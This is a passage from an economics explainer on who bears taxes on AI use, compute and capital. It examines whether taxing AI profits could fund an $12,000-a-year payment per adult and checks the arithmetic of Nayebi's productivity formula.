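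A tax on each use of AI most resembles the gasoline tax in the first section. While computing capacity is short, customers already pay as much as they are willing to, so chip owners bear most of the tax. Once manufacturers can expand supply freely, customers bear most of it. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such taxes only to services that households buy, because taxing business use makes production less efficient. They consider taxes on robots and computing hardware a second choice as long as people still account for most consumption. Gale criticized robot taxes more bluntly, arguing that a washing machine is also a labor-saving robot.

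A tax that reduces investment could hurt or help workers. In most industries, less investment means lower wages, because each worker has less equipment. But if AI replaces workers, a tax that slows its spread may protect their pay for a time. Korinek and Lockwood cite research suggesting that the tax no longer protects pay once labor has lost most of its value.

A capital gains tax like the one Amodei suggests falls mainly on people who sell shares, although owners can avoid it for years by not selling. If it also covered land, it would recover some of what landowners gain from the payments. A 20% tax would take $8,400 of the $42,000 gain on the flat in the first section.

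Rents would rise less if customers bore the tax than if very rich shareholders did, but only because higher prices would take back part of the recipients' money.

### Could AI profits fund a large payment?

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become for taxes on automated production to pay for $12,000 a year per American adult, or 11% of GDP. Automated production here means tasks that machines and software do without workers. The formula can be written as

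required productivity = (b / (T × (1 − c) × k))^σ

Here b is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP, T is the share of the profits the government collects, c is the share of the income that goes on running costs, and k is the share of GDP that automated production would earn at today's productivity. The exponent σ is 0.66 and measures how easily machine-made output can replace other output.

Nayebi sets c at 60% and T at 14.5%, an estimate of the effective federal tax rate on American companies. The other inputs imply a k of about 14%. Machines would then have to become 5.6 times as productive as today on the tasks they can do. If the government collected a third of the profits, 3.2 times would be enough.

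The first of these results is impossible under the model's own assumptions. If costs are 60% of revenue and the government takes 14.5% of the profits, automated production would have to earn 190% of GDP for the government to raise 11% of GDP. Even if machines earned all income, the government would collect only 5.8% of GDP. With costs this high, the government needs at least 27.5% of the profits to fund the payment, however capable AI becomes.

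The result for a one-third share is possible, but machines would then earn 83% of GDP. A payment of 5% of GDP, or about $5,500 per adult, is much easier to fund. At a one-third share, machines would need to be 1.9 times as productive as today and would earn 38% of GDP.

Assuming running costs of 60% may be too pessimistic. Nayebi bases the figure on estimates for OpenAI, and much of what an AI company spends becomes income for chipmakers and power companies, which the government can also tax. But the formula may be too optimistic in counting all revenue from automated production, including money the government already collects and spends on other things.

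Nayebi finds that a government can fund payments more easily when a few AI companies earn large profits. If competition forces AI prices down, customers gain directly, but there is less profit to tax. Households may put the money they save towards housing, so landlords could capture part of the benefit of cheaper AI even if the government makes no payments.

Public ownership could collect more than the present tax system does. Korinek and Lockwood see it as a kind of insurance, because a government's shares would be worth most if AI succeeded and tax revenue from wages fell. A consumption tax could raise a large sum sooner. Americans' consumption is about two thirds of GDP, so a tax of 16.5% would raise 11% of GDP if people didn't evade it or cut their spending. Recipients would pay part of the tax, but Gale has found that a value-added tax combined with a basic income can be more progressive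 than the income tax.

Slower growth would leave much less to share. In one scenario from Dynan and colleagues, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the economy, and GDP is 16% higher after 30 years. Federal revenue as a share of GDP would rise by only 0.14 percentage points, because the existing tax system takes a nearly constant share of income. A payment of 11% of GDP would cost about 80% of the extra income from AI at that point.
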